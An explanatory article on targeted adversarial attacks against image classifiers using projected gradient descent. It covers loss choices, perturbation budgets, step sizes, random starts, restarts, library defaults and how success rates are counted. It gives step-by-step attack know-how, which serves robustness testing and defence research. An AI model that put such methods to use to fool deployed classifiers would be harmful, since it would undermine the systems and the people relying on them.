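# Projected gradient descent as a targeted adversarial attack: random starts, perturbation budgets and success rates

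## What is a targeted adversarial image?

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with small pixel changes computed to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The image is *targeted* if the attacker chose a particular wrong answer in advance, such as the label "airliner" for a photograph of a dog. A person still sees a dog in the altered photograph and often cannot tell it from the original. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. The US standards institute NIST (2025) categorizes it under evasion attacks, which change a model's input but not the model. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is one of the standard methods for making such images.

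### From pixels to a predicted class

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, with one number per pixel for a grey-scale image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore has 150,528 pixel values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale each value to lie between 0 and 1.

The layers of the network turn that list into one score per class. These scores are the *logits*. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that many of the experiments use, has 1,000 classes, so an ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 logits; MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures) have ten classes each. A last function, the softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

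pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The results are positive and add up to 1, so researchers treat them as probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is always the one with the highest logit. For example, if a three-class classifier gives a picture of a cat logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the prediction is "cat".

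*Cross-entropy loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to a stated class, L = −log p. For the cat picture, it is 0.17 if the stated class is cat, 2.17 if it is dog and 3.17 if it is truck. A low loss means the network gives the stated class a high probability. The stated class need not be the correct one, and targeted attacks depend on this.

### One loss, two gradients

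A gradient is a list of slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as one number increases slightly while the others stay fixed. In training, these numbers are the network's *weights*, the millions of internal parameters that determine its output. The training procedure computes the slope for each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the correct classes.

Training searches for the weights θ that minimise loss(θ, x, y), while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and searches for a small change δ to the image that maximises loss(θ, x + δ, y) (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, MIT lecture notes). The attacker needs the *input gradient*, which has one slope per pixel value, or 150,528 slopes for the image above. Obtaining it takes almost no extra computation. Grosse and Ba point out in *Optimizing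 the Input*, a University of Toronto lecture, that the computation used in training can also produce the slope with respect to the input.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that changes too small to see can overturn a confident prediction because their effects add up across many pixel values. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every pixel value by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, raises the score by ε·m·n. No pixel value moves by more than ε, but every shift raises the score, so the total effect grows with the number of pixel values. With 150,528 pixel values and shifts of 8/255 (about 3% of the range), the score rises by roughly 4,700 times m. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move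 the score by about 12 times m if the weights are all of similar size. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they behave enough like them, close to a given image, for the same method to work.

### Any wrong class, or one in particular

Carlini and Wagner define the two kinds of attack by what counts as success. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if C(x′), the class that the model outputs for the altered image x′, is anything other than the correct class. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if C(x′) = t, where t is a wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand.

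In the formulas the difference comes down to a label and a sign. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, prints the one-step versions together:

untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only whether each of its components is positive or negative. An untargeted attack increases the loss for the correct class y and accepts any wrong class as the result. In a well-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues, an untargeted attack makes a model classify a panda as a "gibbon", a class the attacker hadn't chosen. A targeted attack instead decreases the loss for the target class t.

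Lowering the loss for the target class t does not guarantee that the classifier will predict t. Suppose an attack on the cat picture has "truck" as its target and shifts the three logits to 2 for cat, 3 for dog and 2.5 for truck. The loss for truck has dropped from 3.17 to 1.18, but the classifier now predicts "dog". This would be a success for an untargeted attack, but the targeted attack has failed. To succeed, it must make the truck logit larger than every other logit, including any others it has raised.

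An untargeted attack can also succeed by causing only a trivial mistake. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) noted in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that ImageNet has many closely related classes, so such an attack may only make the network confuse one breed of sled dog with another. They wanted "more interesting mistakes", so they aimed each image at the class the network considered least likely for it, which is usually very different from the image's real subject.

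That is one demanding way to choose a target. Carlini and Wagner used three others: a random wrong class, the wrong class that was easiest to reach, and the one that was hardest. For ImageNet they approximated the easiest and hardest by trying 100 random classes, since trying all of them would have taken too long. Two targeted results are hard to compare without knowing how each set of targets was chosen.

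### Norms, budgets and the line from FGSM to PGD

The attack must limit how much the image changes, because otherwise the attacker could simply replace the dog with a photograph of an airliner. This limit is the *perturbation budget*, written ε, and it needs a *norm*, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

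The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Shifting every pixel value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 gives an L∞ size of about 0.03 and an L2 size of about 12. Switching a single pixel value from 0 to 1 gives a size of exactly 1 in both norms. An L∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows only the first change, while an L2 budget of 3 allows only the second. Papers also use different units. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the same budget may appear as ε = 8, 8/255 or 0.031. Neither norm matches human vision exactly, and Carlini and Wagner declined to say which distance measure was best.

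The one-step formulas above are the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 and which uses the whole budget in one step. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues replaced that step with many small ones. Each step computed a fresh gradient, changed pixel values by 1 on the 0–255 scale and, where necessary, clipped them back inside the budget. The least-likely-class attack was the targeted form of this method. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same three researchers, reports that FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, while the iterative least-likely-class method got more than 99% of its images misclassified. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) identified the iterative method as essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a long-established tool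 for optimisation under constraints, and ran it from random starting points within the budget. Sources differ on whether PGD includes the random start. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, by Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), lists it as an on/off setting of PGD in CleverHans, a software library of attacks, and Mądry's own lecture notes describe PGD as starting from the original image. The iterative method of 2016, now usually called I-FGSM, is L∞ PGD without the random start.

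### White-box attacks and transfer

FGSM and PGD both need the input gradient, and computing it requires access to the network's weights. An attack that uses the gradients of the model it is meant to fool is a *white-box* attack. NIST defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption. The assumption is mainly useful for testing, because a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one who knows less.

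An attacker without access to a model's weights can make the image on another model and hope that it also works on the first. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, call the model that supplies the gradients the *surrogate* and the unseen model under attack the *victim*. *Transferability* is how often images made on a surrogate also fool a victim. Targeted transfer requires the victim to output the chosen class, and it happens much less often than untargeted transfer. Computing the image is still a white-box problem, but on the surrogate rather than the victim. The same set of images can therefore have near-perfect success on the surrogate and very little on the victim, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model it was measured on.

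### Counting successes

Suppose an attacker has 100 photographs that an ImageNet classifier labels correctly. The attacker assigns each one a random wrong class, runs a targeted attack and feeds the results back to the classifier.

| Classifier's output after the attack | Images | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen class | 12 | yes | yes |
| Some other wrong class | 78 | yes | no |
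| The correct class | 10 | no | no |

The attack had an untargeted success rate of 90% on the 100 images, but its *targeted success rate*, the share classified as the chosen class, was 12% in the same run. The targeted rate can never be higher than the untargeted rate, because every image classified as the chosen class is also misclassified, but it can be lower by almost any amount. If errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, a randomly chosen target would account for one in nine errors on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and one in 999 on ImageNet, which has 1,000.

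So the definition of "attack success rate" needs checking wherever the term appears. Wang and colleagues define it as the share of adversarial images that the model labels as anything but the true class, which is the untargeted measure. The figure of more than 99% for the least-likely-class method is also a misclassification rate, even though the method aims at one class, so it does not show how many images reached that class.

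People who build defences usually report *robust accuracy* instead, which is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. This share is calculated over the whole test set, including images that the model got wrong before the attack. If the 100 photographs above were the ones the model originally classified correctly in a test set of 125, and the other 25 stayed wrong, robust accuracy would be 10 out of 125, or 8%.

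The most widely used way to raise that figure is *adversarial training*, in which the developer keeps generating adversarial images against the current state of the network and trains it to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. The network and the budget were the same each time, so testing with a weak attack can overstate a network's robust accuracy.

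Their results for an adversarially trained MNIST network also include a targeted attack. The network's accuracy was 92.7% under this attack and 93.2% under untargeted PGD with the same number of steps. These similar accuracies don't show that the two attacks were about equally effective, because a targeted attack succeeds only when the network assigns the image to the chosen class. At most 7.3% of the images can have landed in that class, and the real share may well have been smaller, since the network already misread 1.2% of the digits with no attack.

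## How does PGD steer an image towards a chosen class?

PGD lowers the loss for the target class in many small steps, and after each step it returns the image to the allowed set. In that set every pixel value lies within the budget and is also a valid pixel value, between 0 and 1. SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for a software library of attacks, states the targeted problem in this form:

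minimise L(θ, x + δ, t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change in the attacker's chosen norm. No formula gives the best δ for a deep network, so PGD searches for a good one.

### The algorithm line by line

With an L∞ budget ε, a step size α and T steps, the attack runs as follows.

1. Draw a random number between −ε and ε for each pixel value, with every number in that range equally likely. Add these numbers to the original image x and clip the result to between 0 and 1. This gives the starting image x⁰.
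2. Feed the current image xᵏ to the network and compute the loss for the target class t.
3. Compute the input gradient and keep only the sign of each component.
4. Move each pixel value by α against its sign: down where the slope is positive, up where it is negative.
5. Project. If a pixel value is now more than ε from its original, set it to the nearest value within ε.
6. Clip. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
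7. Repeat lines 2 to 6 until T steps are complete.
8. Round each value to the nearest of the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store, and check which class the network outputs.

Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, write lines 2 to 6 as a single update:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵏ, t)))

The symbol Π stands for the projection and the clipping together. As with the one-step formulas, replacing the minus with a plus and the target t with the correct class y makes the attack untargeted.

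Both changes are necessary. A minus sign with the correct class makes the network more confident in the right answer, and a plus sign with the target class moves the image away from the target. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, always uses a plus sign, but in targeted mode it first multiplies the loss by −1, which gives the same update.

Projection replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. Under L∞ this is easy, because each pixel value has its own allowed interval, from max(0, x − ε) to min(1, x + ε). Clipping each value separately to its interval gives the nearest allowed image.

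An attacker who skips the rounding in line 8 can overstate the success rate, because the search uses fractional pixel values that an image file cannot store. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constrained Gradient Descent* that rounding made some successful PGD images fail. After every step, they therefore rounded a copy of the image, clipped it to the budget and counted a success only if the network put that copy in the target class. Otherwise, the search continued from the unrounded image. They also used only budgets that are a whole number of pixel levels. With ε = 8/255, each pixel's upper and lower limits are levels that a file can store, so rounding cannot push a pixel outside the budget. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST budget of 0.3 is 76.5 levels, so rounding a pixel at its limit can overshoot the budget by half a level.

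Cornelius and colleagues used the targeted update against SHIELD, a defence that compresses each image at randomly varying JPEG quality and takes a majority vote of four networks. PGD cannot compute a gradient through JPEG compression or a vote, so they substituted a smooth approximation of the compression and averaged the networks' logits. They targeted the least likely class, using 20 steps and a budget of 16/255. Of 1,000 ImageNet images, the defended system classified 643 as the target class, 17 correctly, and the other 340 as other wrong classes.

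### One pixel from start to finish

With ε = 8, a pixel with value 120 on the 0–255 scale can range from 112 to 128. Suppose its random draw is −6, so it starts at 114. If a brighter pixel would lower the loss for the target class throughout the run, the slope is negative and every step adds α = 2.

| Step | Value after the step | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 114 |
| 1 | 116 | 116 |
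| 2 | 118 | 118 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 122 | 122 |
| 5 | 124 | 124 |
| 6 | 126 | 126 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 |
| 8 | 130 | 128 |
| 9 | 130 | 128 |

The pixel reaches its limit of 128 after seven steps. The first three only undo the random start, since the pixel would have reached 128 in four steps from its original value of 120. After the seventh step, each further step takes it to 130 and the projection returns it to 128.

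The pixel can still move away from 128 after projection. The slope depends on the whole image, so its sign may flip as the other pixels change. If it flips at step 10, the pixel drops to 126. A pixel near the end of the scale has less room to move. One with an original value of 3 can go up to 11 but only down to 0 (black), because clipping removes the part of the budget below 0.

### Why the step uses only the sign

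Close to the current image, the loss is nearly a straight-line function of the pixel values. If g is the gradient and v is a small step, then

L(x + v) ≈ L(x) + g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ

The attacker wants the step that lowers this sum the most while moving no pixel value by more than α. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can minimise the terms separately. The lowest that gᵢvᵢ can go is −α|gᵢ|, and it gets there when vᵢ is α in the direction opposite to the slope. The best step is therefore

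v = −α · sign(g)

and it lowers the loss by α(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). This is why the sign step is the *steepest descent* step under L∞. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024), which studies methods for training networks, proves the same result for sign-based training steps. The size of a slope affects how much the attacker gains from a pixel, but it doesn't affect how far that pixel should move. Under L∞, moving one pixel by the full α leaves every other pixel's allowance untouched, so there is no reason to hold back even where the slope is tiny.

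Under L2 the pixels share one allowance. A large change to one pixel leaves less for the rest, and the attacker does best by spending most where the slopes are steepest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no step of L2 length α can lower the straight-line estimate by more than α‖g‖₂, and the step that achieves this is

v = −α · g / ‖g‖₂

The L2 step uses the gradient rescaled to length α, as *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) also derives. For two pixel values with loss slopes of 3 and −4 and α = 0.01, the L∞ step is (−0.01, +0.01) and lowers the loss by about 0.07. The L2 step is (−0.006, +0.008) and lowers it by about 0.05. The L∞ step is also longer when measured in L2, so its larger drop does not make it the better attack.

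Projection differs between the two norms as well. If the total perturbation δ is longer than ε in L2, the attack shrinks all of it by the same factor:

δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂

The perturbation becomes shorter but keeps its direction. The attack then clips pixels to the valid range. This cannot push the image back outside the budget, because clipping only moves a pixel towards its original value.

According to Mądry and colleagues, a practical reason to use the sign step is that it makes the step size easier to choose. Raw gradients can be thousands of times larger on one image than on another, while a sign step of 0.01 moves every pixel with a non-zero slope by 0.01. The rescaled L2 step has a similar advantage because its length is always α.

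Both derivations rely on the straight-line approximation, which gets worse as the step gets longer. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that a single step using the whole budget ε comes within an error of order ε² of the best possible perturbation. A step ten times shorter has about a hundredth of the error, so ten short steps, each with a recomputed gradient, would accumulate only about a tenth of the error of one long step. This is the main argument for PGD over the single step of FGSM.

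### How large should a step be?

The allowed interval for a pixel is 2ε wide, and T steps of size α cover a distance of at most αT. A pixel that starts at one end can reach the other only if

αT ≥ 2ε

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST attack does not meet this condition. Its 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the interval is 0.6 wide at ε = 0.3. A pixel that starts in the lowest third of the interval cannot reach the top, even if the gradient points that way at every step. This matters less on MNIST than it would for photographs, because most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white. A black pixel can only move between 0 and 0.3, which takes at most 30 steps to cross.

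Raising the number of steps to 100, enough to cross any interval, lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%. The longer reach may explain some of that drop, but the extra steps also gave the attack more time to improve pixels that were already within reach. The seven-step CIFAR-10 attack also falls just short, because seven steps of 2 levels cover only 14 levels of a 16-level interval. The 20-step version covers 40 levels.

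An attack can meet the condition and still not use its full budget. The condition assumes that a pixel always moves in the same direction, but the sign can change between steps, and a pixel that goes up, down and up again changes little overall. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) measured success over a wide range of budgets, so they needed an attack that could reach the edge of each one. With some standard step sizes it did not, and the effective budget was significantly lower than the stated ε. A success rate from such a run applies to that lower budget.

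To address this, they treated the perturbation as a random walk, in which T steps of length α typically end about α√T from the start. For an L2 budget of ε, this suggests a step size of ε/√T. With 16 steps, that is ε/4, whereas dividing the budget evenly among the steps would give ε/16. They thought the steps were almost certainly not random, but found the assumption useful and doubled the resulting step size to be safe.

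Steps can also be too large. With a step size of 2ε or more, every pixel with a non-zero slope lands on one end of its interval at every step. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tested untargeted PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with step sizes from ε down to ε/75, using 150 steps and keeping the best of ten random starts. A step size of ε/10 performed best on average under L∞, and ε/4 was best or close to best under L2. The L2 result matches the step size that the random-walk argument gives for 16 steps, although Croce and Hein used 150.

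More recent work still uses steps of about this size. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) used 20 steps of ε/4 under L∞, enough to cross the interval two and a half times. The loss levelled off before the last step at both budgets it tested.

With a fixed step size, PGD often ends up alternating between the same few images at the edge of the budget when no adversarial image is within reach. In the simplest case, the gradient points to a spot just outside the budget. One step overshoots it sideways, the next comes back, and projection keeps returning the image to the same two places. Once the attack revisits an image exactly, it computes the same gradient and repeats the same steps indefinitely. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) stopped the attack at that point, which saved up to 96% of the computation and left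 the measured robustness unchanged. They tested untargeted attacks, but the argument also applies to targeted PGD, provided the update rule is fixed and the network always gives the same output for the same image.

Successful runs are usually short. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, the same researchers needed a median of three steps of 1/255 to cause an error, with a budget of 4/255. They started at the original image, so in at least half the cases no pixel had moved by more than 3/255. Some images on defended models took thousands of steps. Reaching a particular class generally takes longer than causing any error, so the median of three is a poor guide to targeted runs.

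Croce and Hein proposed a different remedy in 2020, an attack called Auto-PGD. It adjusts the step size as it runs and adds momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. They credited its strength partly to avoiding cycles. Doldo and colleagues dispute that avoiding cycles helps much. They found that Auto-PGD often did no better than PGD with a fixed step, and sometimes did worse.

### Which loss should the attack minimise?

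Nothing in the update requires cross-entropy. Any loss will do if lowering it tends to lift the target logit above the others, and the choice determines which logits each step works on. For a targeted attack, cross-entropy written in terms of the logits is

L = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiating with respect to the logits gives pₜ − 1 for the target and pⱼ for every other class. The input gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

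∇ₓL = −(1 − pₜ) ∇ₓzₜ + Σⱼ≠ₜ pⱼ ∇ₓzⱼ

The cat picture in the previous section has logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck. With truck as the target, the weights are 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and −0.96 for truck. A step against this gradient mostly raises the truck logit and lowers the cat logit, and does little to lower the dog logit. If dog then becomes the most likely class, its weight rises with its probability. With logits of 2 for cat, 3 for dog and 2.5 for truck, the weight is 0.51 on dog and only 0.19 on cat.

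The gradient in this formula vanishes as pₜ approaches 1. The first weight goes to zero, and so do all the others, because the remaining probabilities add up to 1 − pₜ. In a targeted attack this happens at the end, after the network outputs the chosen class. In an untargeted attack the stated class is the correct one, so if the network is very confident, the gradient is smallest at the beginning.

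The sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so small gradients are a problem only when limited numerical precision rounds them to zero. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, a class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads the rest by about 17, and the term for that class then drops out of the gradient. If the other terms also round to zero, the sign is zero and the pixel does not change. When this happens late in the attack, it is harmless on the model under attack, but it can limit how well the image transfers to other models.

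The *margin loss*, which researchers also call the Carlini–Wagner or CW loss, compares the target only with its strongest rival:

L = maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ

It is negative exactly when the network outputs the target class. Its weights are always +1 and −1, so they do not shrink as the network grows more confident. The *target-logit loss*, L = −zₜ, is simpler. Its weight is also constant, but it ignores all other logits, so it can keep falling while another logit rises faster than the target logit.

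Lin and colleagues found a weakness in the margin loss. Lowering the strongest rival may raise another class, which becomes the strongest rival at the next step. In one CIFAR-10 example, two wrong classes alternated as the top prediction and the target never overtook both. Such alternation was common. On one adversarially trained model, the prediction for 226 of 512 images switched to the same class at least ten times at some budget.

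Their *Minimal Difference loss* puts pressure on every class that is still ahead of the target:

L = Σᵢ max(0, zᵢ + c − zₜ)

The tiny constant c (10⁻¹⁵) breaks ties. Classes already below the target contribute nothing, so the attack does not push them lower. The four losses treat the original cat picture differently. In the table, a step tends to lower logits with positive weights and raise those with negative weights.

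| Loss, with truck as target | Value | Weight on cat | Weight on dog | Weight on truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 | −0.96 |
| Margin | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Target-logit | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Minimal Difference | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Lin and colleagues compared losses by running Auto-PGD for 100 steps in white-box attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Attacks using the Minimal Difference loss found on average 0.5% to 12.3% more targeted adversarial images than attacks using the other losses, depending on the dataset and model. The other losses were cross-entropy, the margin loss and the *difference of logits ratio*, which divides the gap between the target and correct logits by the spread among the highest logits. They did not test the target-logit loss.

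The gains, such as 12.3%, are relative increases in the number of images attacked successfully, not percentage-point increases in the success rate. On one CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 16/255, the new loss succeeded on an average of 363 images per 10,000 that the margin loss missed, and failed on 86 where the margin loss succeeded. The net gain is 277 images, or 2.8 percentage points. No loss succeeded on every image that the others did, so an attacker with enough compute can succeed on more images by trying several losses.

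The same researchers also questioned the projection step. The loss does not depend on the budget, so the gradient may keep pushing pixels out of the budget while the projection cancels the movement, even if a successful image lies in another direction inside it. Their alternative attack, Constrained Gradient Descent, lets pixels leave the budget for a while and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. It also uses the size of each slope as well as its sign. It found 0.3% to 1.3% more successful images on average than Auto-PGD with the Minimal Difference loss, and took 11% to 19% less time. Most of the improvement over the older losses on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the new loss, and less from replacing the projection.

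### What software libraries run by default

"PGD with default settings" can mean quite different attacks in different libraries. Torchattacks uses ten steps of 2/255, a budget of 8/255 and a random start. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) uses 100 steps of 0.1 with a budget of 0.3 and starts from the original image, so its default PGD attack is actually I-FGSM. Foolbox lets the user choose the budget and sets the step size to the same fraction of it as in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST attack. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd* gives no default budget, step size or number of steps, and turns the random start off. The table lists the L∞ settings.

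| Library | Budget ε | Step α | Steps T | Reach αT as a multiple of 2ε | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torchattacks | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 1.25 | on |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 16.7 | off |
| Foolbox | user's choice | ε/30 | 40 | 0.67 | on |
| SecML-Torch | user's choice | user's choice | user's choice | depends on the choices | off |

Changing one default without adjusting the others can spoil an attack. If an ART user lowers the budget to 8/255 but keeps the step size of 0.1, each step is 25.5 levels in an interval only 16 levels wide, so every pixel that moves lands on one of its two limits. If a Torchattacks user raises the budget to 16/255, the default ten steps of 2 levels cover only 20 of the interval's 32 levels. The usage example in the Torchattacks documentation combines ten steps of 1/255 with a budget of 8/255, which is also too short to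 cross the interval from a random start.

Defaults also differ between libraries and have changed over time. An older version of CleverHans defaulted to ten steps of 0.05, a budget of 0.3 and a random start. Its documentation describes the attack without a random start as the Basic Iterative Method, another name for I-FGSM.

Two implementations of PGD can give different results with the same settings. SecML-Torch can run PGD through its own code, Foolbox or a third library, and its tutorial tries all three on the same five CIFAR-10 images, with "dog" as the target. Each run started at the original image and took ten steps of 0.02, with a perturbation budget of 0.2. Two implementations moved all five images into the target class, but the Foolbox version moved only one. Five images are far too few to rank the libraries. The tutorial does not explain the gap, but random starts cannot be the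 cause because none of the runs used one.

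## What does a random starting point add to the attack?

A random start moves the attack away from the original image before it computes its first gradient. This helps when the gradient at the original image is a poor guide. It also makes repeated runs useful, since PGD without a random start normally follows the same path each time.

### Why the original image can be a poor place to start

*Gradient masking* occurs when a network's gradients are nearly useless to an attacker even though adversarial images exist within the budget. The gradients may be too small to use or may point in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

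*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes an extreme case of tiny gradients. A defended CIFAR-10 network kept 90.2% accuracy under untargeted PGD with cross-entropy loss and a budget of 8/255, because its correct logit was so much larger than the others that the gradient rounded to zero. Croce and Hein then divided all the logits by a million, which shrinks the gaps between them without changing any prediction. The same attack cut accuracy to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with a larger step size, which showed that the network had almost no real robustness.

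A random start is unlikely to help when the cross-entropy gradient vanishes because the correct logit has a large lead, since the lead is probably similar at every nearby image. Rescaling the logits or changing the loss works better. Targeted attacks mostly avoid the problem, because their cross-entropy gradient vanishes only as they succeed.

Random starts are more useful against misleading gradients. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied an Inception v3 ImageNet network that Kurakin's group had adversarially trained on one-step attacks. Such training can lower the loss either by making the network robust or by making its loss surface so curved around each image that a one-step attack produces only weak perturbations. The second had happened here. A one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on the ordinary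 Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version, even though the latter's gradients were longer on average (0.17 against 0.10).

### A random step before the gradient

To get out of the curved region, Tramèr and colleagues put a random step before the gradient step. In its targeted form, the attack is

x′ = x + α · sign(r)

x_adv = x′ − (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, t))

where r is a list of random numbers, one per pixel value, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They set α to half the budget. Each pixel value therefore moves by ε/2 in a random direction and then by ε/2 in the direction the gradient recommends. If the two moves agree, the pixel value ends at the limit of the budget; if they disagree, it returns to where it began. Ignoring clipping, about half the pixel values end up unchanged, so one might expect a weaker attack than FGSM.

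The attack with a random start was stronger on every network tested. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images that four of the networks misclassified, with a perturbation budget of 16/256 and the least likely class as the target.

| Network | No attack | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.0 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
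| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0 | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.6 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8 | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

The one-step attack raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error rate by less than five percentage points, but adding a random step first brought the error rate to 64.8%. A random step followed by a gradient step worked better against this network than two gradient steps, while two gradient steps did more damage to the other three networks. All these figures count any wrong answer as an error.

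The random step helps a white-box attacker get a better gradient from the network under attack, but it made the images transfer less well to other networks. A one-step attack is still not a thorough test, even with a random start. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on these randomised one-step images, and it classified over 90% of such images correctly but only 18.0% of those made with 20-step PGD.

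Mądry and colleagues cite the randomised one-step attack as earlier work, but they choose the random starting point from anywhere within the perturbation budget instead of moving every pixel value by a fixed amount.

### The arithmetic of restarts

With restarts, the attacker runs PGD several times on an image and counts a success if any run succeeds. Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All r runs fail with probability (1 − p)ʳ, so the chance of at least one success is

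1 − (1 − p)ʳ

If each run from a random start has probability p = 0.05 of succeeding on an image, at least one of twenty independent runs succeeds with probability 0.64. Additional runs don't help on an image for which p is 0.

| Chance of success per run | 20 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

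In a targeted attack, p is the chance of reaching the chosen class. This is usually lower than the chance of causing any error, so a targeted attack can need more restarts.

How much restarts help depends on how the chance of success varies between images, which can't be worked out from the success rate of a single run over a whole test set. Suppose that, out of 100 images, the attack always succeeds on 50, succeeds with probability 0.05 per run on 10, and never succeeds on 40. On average, one run succeeds on 50.5 images, and twenty runs together succeed on 56.4. More runs can't raise the total above 60. If the attack instead had a 50.5% chance of success on every image, one run would have the same average result, but a second would raise the total to about 75. Real test sets tend to look more like the first case, with many images on which the attack succeeds easily, many on which every run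 fails, and a few in between.

Failed runs also don't prove that an image is robust. An image with p = 0.14 survives twenty runs about 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of success on an image, an attacker needs roughly 3/p runs, which is about 60 for p = 0.05 and 3,000 for p = 0.001. The attacker can save computation by restarting only on the images that have survived so far.

### More steps or more starts?

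Mądry and colleagues varied the number of steps and the number of starts in untargeted attacks on their adversarially trained MNIST network. The compute PGD needs is roughly proportional to the number of gradients it calculates, which is the number of steps multiplied by the number of starts.

| Steps | Starts | Gradients per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
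| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Going from 40 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with 60 extra gradients, or about 43 gradients per point. Going from one start to twenty lowered it by 2.8 points with 760 extra gradients, or about 271 per point. The longer run therefore needed fewer extra gradients per point, but the two attacks didn't use the same total number of gradients. One 100-step run uses as many as two and a half 40-step runs, which the table doesn't include. The second start probably also lowers accuracy more than the twentieth, so an average over all twenty overstates the gradients per point for the early restarts.

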